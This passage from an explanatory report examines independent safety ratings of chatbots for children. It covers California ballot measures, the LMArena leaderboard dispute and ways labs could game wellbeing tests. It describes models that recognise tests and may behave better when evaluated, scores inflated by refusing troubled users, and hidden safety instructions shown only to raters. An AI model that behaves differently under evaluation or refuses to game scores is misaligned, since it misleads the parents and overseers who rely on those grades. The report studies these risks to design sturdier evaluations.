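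Newsom vetoed a different child-safety bill the same month. Common Sense Media had co-sponsored it and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Each organisation then planned its own California ballot measure. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems.

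On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their California ballot measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate users' ages, stop targeting advertisements at children and undergo annual independent safety audits. Companies would report the audits to California's attorney general, who could seek financial penalties. Common Sense Media dropped its earlier plan to let individuals sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child-safety groups called the protections insufficient.

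The proposal has not yet produced any audits. If labs could choose and pay their own auditors, the audits would repeat Gujarat's mistake with its factories. Parents would also learn little from a report that only the attorney general saw. The partnership also raised a question about Common Sense Media's independence, since it was writing rules with a company it rates. But the Institute's harsh verdict on ChatGPT nine months later suggests the partnership didn't get OpenAI much leniency.

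JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states this year, 16 of which had become law by the end of July. It concludes that voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm from social media and that AI companies haven't shown enough commitment to confirming safety on their own. It also finds a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing and recommends making companies disclose more. The lesson from social media is an analogy, and JCOTS admits there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause harm across the population, so it recommends that Virginia review the effects of any law it passes.

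Unlike voluntary disclosure, compulsory disclosure includes labs that would rather stay silent and can hold every lab to the same definition. Voluntary disclosure lets OpenAI cite its hotline data without publishing them. A law could require every lab to report the share of teenagers' crisis conversations in which it showed a hotline, and how long parents waited for an alert. Inspectors could check a random sample of the records, as engineers did in Gujarat.

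Outside raters are faster, though. The Institute published its assessment seven weeks after OpenAI announced teen mode, while California's first reports will arrive nearly two years after Newsom signed the law. A rater can also change its questions as soon as chatbots change, whereas labs may have moved on to a different kind of product by the time a measure fixed in law produces its first figures.

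## How chatbot wellbeing scores can be gamed and what makes it harder

If parents and schools start to choose chatbots by independent grades, labs will have a reason to raise their grades in whatever way is easiest. There seems to be no documented case of a lab gaming a wellbeing test. The best evidence of how AI companies game scores comes from a leaderboard that ranks models by how much people like their replies.

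### The LMArena leaderboard

On Arena (formerly LMArena), anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 11 points wins about 52%.

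In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests. They found that companies could test many unreleased models under anonymous labels, then release the best one and publish only its score. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March 2025, and academic labs tested none.

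A company can benefit from luck by picking the best of several scores, just as it can by shopping among raters. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' scores were within the margin of error. They were, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a company exploits this random error when it submits many variants. If these are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

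The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new users vote.

New votes remove the luck, but a company that tests 27 variants also learns which one voters like best, and that advantage lasts. LMArena considers this legitimate, because a good leaderboard should help companies find their best model. For a wellbeing score, this would be legitimate only if the test measured something good for users.

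Both the researchers and Arena had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena sells private tests to the labs it ranks, according to Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*.

Meta also submitted a different model to LMArena from the one it released. Meta disclosed in fine print that the Llama 4 model on the leaderboard was an experimental version "optimized for conversationality", according to an account in the AI Incident Database. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark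 rankings*.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, if a company tested a model anonymously before release, the model's score stays "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that wants a score at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, already included these rules but also let companies choose a model's hidden instructions, an option the current version no longer mentions.

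Companies can still test several private variants and keep the results to themselves. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every result to be published permanently.

### Routes to a better wellbeing score

A lab could game a test by training its model on the published items. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the LMArena leaderboard and scored them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. When the share of leaderboard data rose from 0 to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but their performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard, unlike the live leaderboard, is a fixed set of 500 items graded by an AI judge. Most wellbeing benchmarks are also fixed sets graded by an AI judge, so the result may apply better to them than to the leaderboard.

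Some wellbeing tests would be easy to train for. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, the simulated user turns down outside help with up to ten scripted lines, starting with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." A lab could train its model to repeat a referral after each line.

There is no sign that a lab has done this. On EUDAIMONIA, Grok-4.7 led GPT-6-Astra by 5.4 points on the public messages and by only slightly less, 3.9 points, on the conversations that Huang and colleagues kept secret.

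A lab could also pass a test that checks only for a hotline number by automatically adding one to every message that contains certain words, even when the reply is harmful. A rater can prevent this by failing any reply that gives harmful help, whatever else it contains. Transluce found replies that included both a plea to seek support and a farewell note, but these were probably not attempts to game a test, since its chief scientist told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests.

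Refusing to talk to troubled users would raise a score that counts only harmful replies. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian et al., 2026) cites research in which refusals left vulnerable users feeling abandoned. In the paper's own study, 32 people who used AI for mental-health support rated examples of refusals 3.6 on average, on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and 21 mental-health professionals rated them 4.1. The examples came mostly from people's complaints, so typical refusals may be better. Still, a test shouldn't give full marks for a reply that users and professionals rate as neutral at best.

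A lab could game a wellbeing test by submitting a special version of its chatbot, as Meta did on LMArena. Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Teen*, ran 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots and scored them on 22 criteria developed with clinicians. In about half the conversations, they added a hidden instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first. The failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. A lab that used such an instruction only for a rater's accounts could greatly improve its score without changing anything for its customers.

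The instruction helped much less with some problems than with others. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. Many of the improved replies only partly met the criteria. For emotional dependence, the share of replies that fully met them seems to have risen only from about 4% to 18%. A lab could advertise the drop in failures without mentioning how few replies were fully adequate.

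A wellbeing score may not describe the product people use, even when nobody cheats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. Results through the same API reversed completely within two months. Such changes make it hard to prove that a lab gave a rater a special version, because an ordinary update could produce the same difference.

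Labs can also advertise only the test results that favor them. Anthropic and OpenAI could each claim the best result on Mpathic's suicide benchmark, one for its overall score and the other for avoiding harmful replies. Neither would have to mention that, according to Axios, all the chatbots did worse on Mpathic's eating-disorder test. In SAFE-Teen, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the extra instruction, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest with it.

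Finally, a lab could train its model to write in a style AI judges favour. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that judge models prefer longer answers and their own writing. It also cites a study that found no preference for length in a judge given specific criteria for each test item. Using several judges may help too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) describes a medical study in which a panel of three AI judges did better than the level of agreement between clinicians.

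Nobody seems to have shown that a lab has exploited a judge in a wellbeing test, but the checks on judges don't rule it out. In SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the majority of clinicians 91% of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of replies was moderate (0.66, where 1 is perfect) and was measured on only 58 cases.

### Models that recognise a test

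A model might behave better in a test if it can tell it is being tested, even if nobody at the lab intended this. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Their results mean that a model shown one of each would pick out the test 76–89% of the time. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also finds this ability in open models, whose weights anyone can download, and warns that benchmark scores may be best-case figures.

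A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily do so unprompted, or behave differently as a result. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

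There seems to be no published evidence that models behave differently in wellbeing tests when they detect that the user is simulated. A model that detects that a suicidal user is simulated might respond more carefully because someone is grading it, or less carefully because nobody can get hurt. If models respond more carefully, the very low rates of harmful replies in recent crisis tests make chatbots look safer than they are.

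### Remedies and their costs

Secret test items make training on the test harder, but they don't stay secret for long, because a lab can see every message a rater sends to its model. On Arena, for example, companies that host their own models can collect every prompt users send to those models. Raters therefore need new items for each round, and good ones are expensive. Twelve clinicians, for instance, helped develop SAFE-Teen's 106 basic scenarios and its scoring rules.

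Rewriting real messages is a cheaper way to create test items. Huang and colleagues asked seven people to tell rewritten messages from real ones, and the participants were right only 29% of the time, worse than guessing. Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from checking the grades, but a rater can publish old items once it has replaced them.

Longer conversations catch models that respond safely at first but fail under pressure. Failures on substance misuse rose by 11.9 percentage points when SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers pushed back against a refusal, and failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points when they turned down outside help. Both figures are for chatbots without the extra instruction. With it, the increase in emotional dependence failures almost disappeared.

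Lengthening test conversations further may add little. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tried simulated conversations of 10 to 30 turns and found that most had settled into a pattern by about turn 15. This may be because the users were simulated, whereas real people bring new events and moods to a chatbot for months. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) offers a way to check this by comparing simulated users with real ones on their emotions, their knowledge and what they reveal about themselves.

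Testing through ordinary consumer accounts makes it harder for labs to give raters a special version of a chatbot, and it gives more accurate results. For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through their websites. Scores averaged 3.4 points higher through the API across nine benchmarks, including one for sycophancy. The researchers have released their software, so other raters can use it.

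The main drawback of consumer accounts is that testing is slow, since the researchers limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours. New accounts may also behave differently from established ones, as the dispute over ChatGPT's parental alerts suggests.

Using a random sample of real conversations would avoid the problem of chatbots detecting tests. An independent auditor could read the conversations at the lab and publish only the failure rates. But OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so the auditor would have to sample about 200,000 users to find 300 of them. In practice the auditor would need software to pick out likely cases, and a lab that supplied the software could influence what the auditor saw. Many users would also object to strangers reading their conversations, even with names removed.

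Following users for months is the hardest method to game, because a lab would have to leave people better off to score well. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals, some of which researchers can assess with established questionnaires. But most companies release new models less than six months apart, so a six-month study would often end after the lab had replaced the model.

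Penalties for over-refusal make it harder for a chatbot to score well by turning troubled users away. The scoring rules in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), for example, reward a chatbot for validating users' feelings and working with them, as well as for detecting suicide risk. But too large a penalty could push labs to let chatbots answer questions they should refuse, so clinicians would have to agree on which requests are harmless.

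Labs could also pay into a common fund that assigns raters to them at random, as in the Gujarat experiment with factory auditors. This would stop labs from choosing a lenient rater, but they would probably join only if a law or a large group of buyers required it. Random assignment would also work less well with five labs than with hundreds of factories because each rater would soon be assigned the same labs again, so repeat checks by a second rater would matter more.

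| Remedy | Who offers it today |
|---|---|
| Hidden items | Huang and colleagues hold back 229 conversations; Mock and colleagues withhold their full scenarios |
| Long conversations | Mock and colleagues, up to 20 exchanges; *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 20 turns |
| Consumer accounts | The Youth AI Safety Institute; *LLM Spirals of Delusion* |
| Samples of real chats | Labs, which study their own users; no outside rater seems to have independent access |
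| Follow-up of users | Researchers in a few trials, but no rating |
| Penalties for over-refusal | *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, in part; Mpathic, which scores helpfulness as well as safety |
| Pooled funding with random assignment | Apparently nobody |

### An example with four assistants

Suppose a rater tests four assistants through consumer accounts, using new, unpublished items. The items are 200 crisis conversations of 5 turns, 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as medicines or grief, and 200 conversations of 40 turns in which the user becomes steadily more distressed or deluded. All the scores below are invented.

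| Assistant | Short crises handled safely | Harmless questions answered | Long conversations handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 40% | 95% |
| B | 94% | 88% | 58% |
| C | 90% | 84% | 86% |
| D | 84% | 92% | 66% |

Assistant A does well in crises because it refuses almost anything sensitive. B starts well but gives in when users persist. The ranking depends on which columns the rater includes:

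| What the rater averages | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short crises only | A (98) | B (94) | C (90) | D (84) |
| Short crises and harmless questions | B (91) | D (88) | C (87) | A (69) |
| All three | C (87) | D (81) | B (80) | A (78) |

A falls from first to last, and C rises from third to first although its results haven't changed. With 200 conversations per test, chance would typically shift the 4-point difference between B and C on short crises by about 3 points, so that difference is too small for a parent to rely on. The 28-point difference between them in long conversations is far too large to be due to chance.

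The rater could also grade each assistant by its weakest result, as crash testers do for each part of the dummy's body. C would then score 84, D 66, B 58 and A 40. The order is the same as when all three results are averaged, but the gaps are much wider, and A's maker could no longer make up for A's refusals of harmless questions by making it slightly safer in a crisis.

The long conversations account for 8,000 of the 9,200 messages the rater sends to each assistant. At 150 messages every three hours, testing one assistant would take about eight days. This is slow, but an independent rater could manage it for every major release.

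The makers would still argue about the weights. If short crises counted for 80% of the average and the other two tests for 10% each, A would again come first, with 92. The rater should publish its weights before testing and show all three results beside the overall grade.
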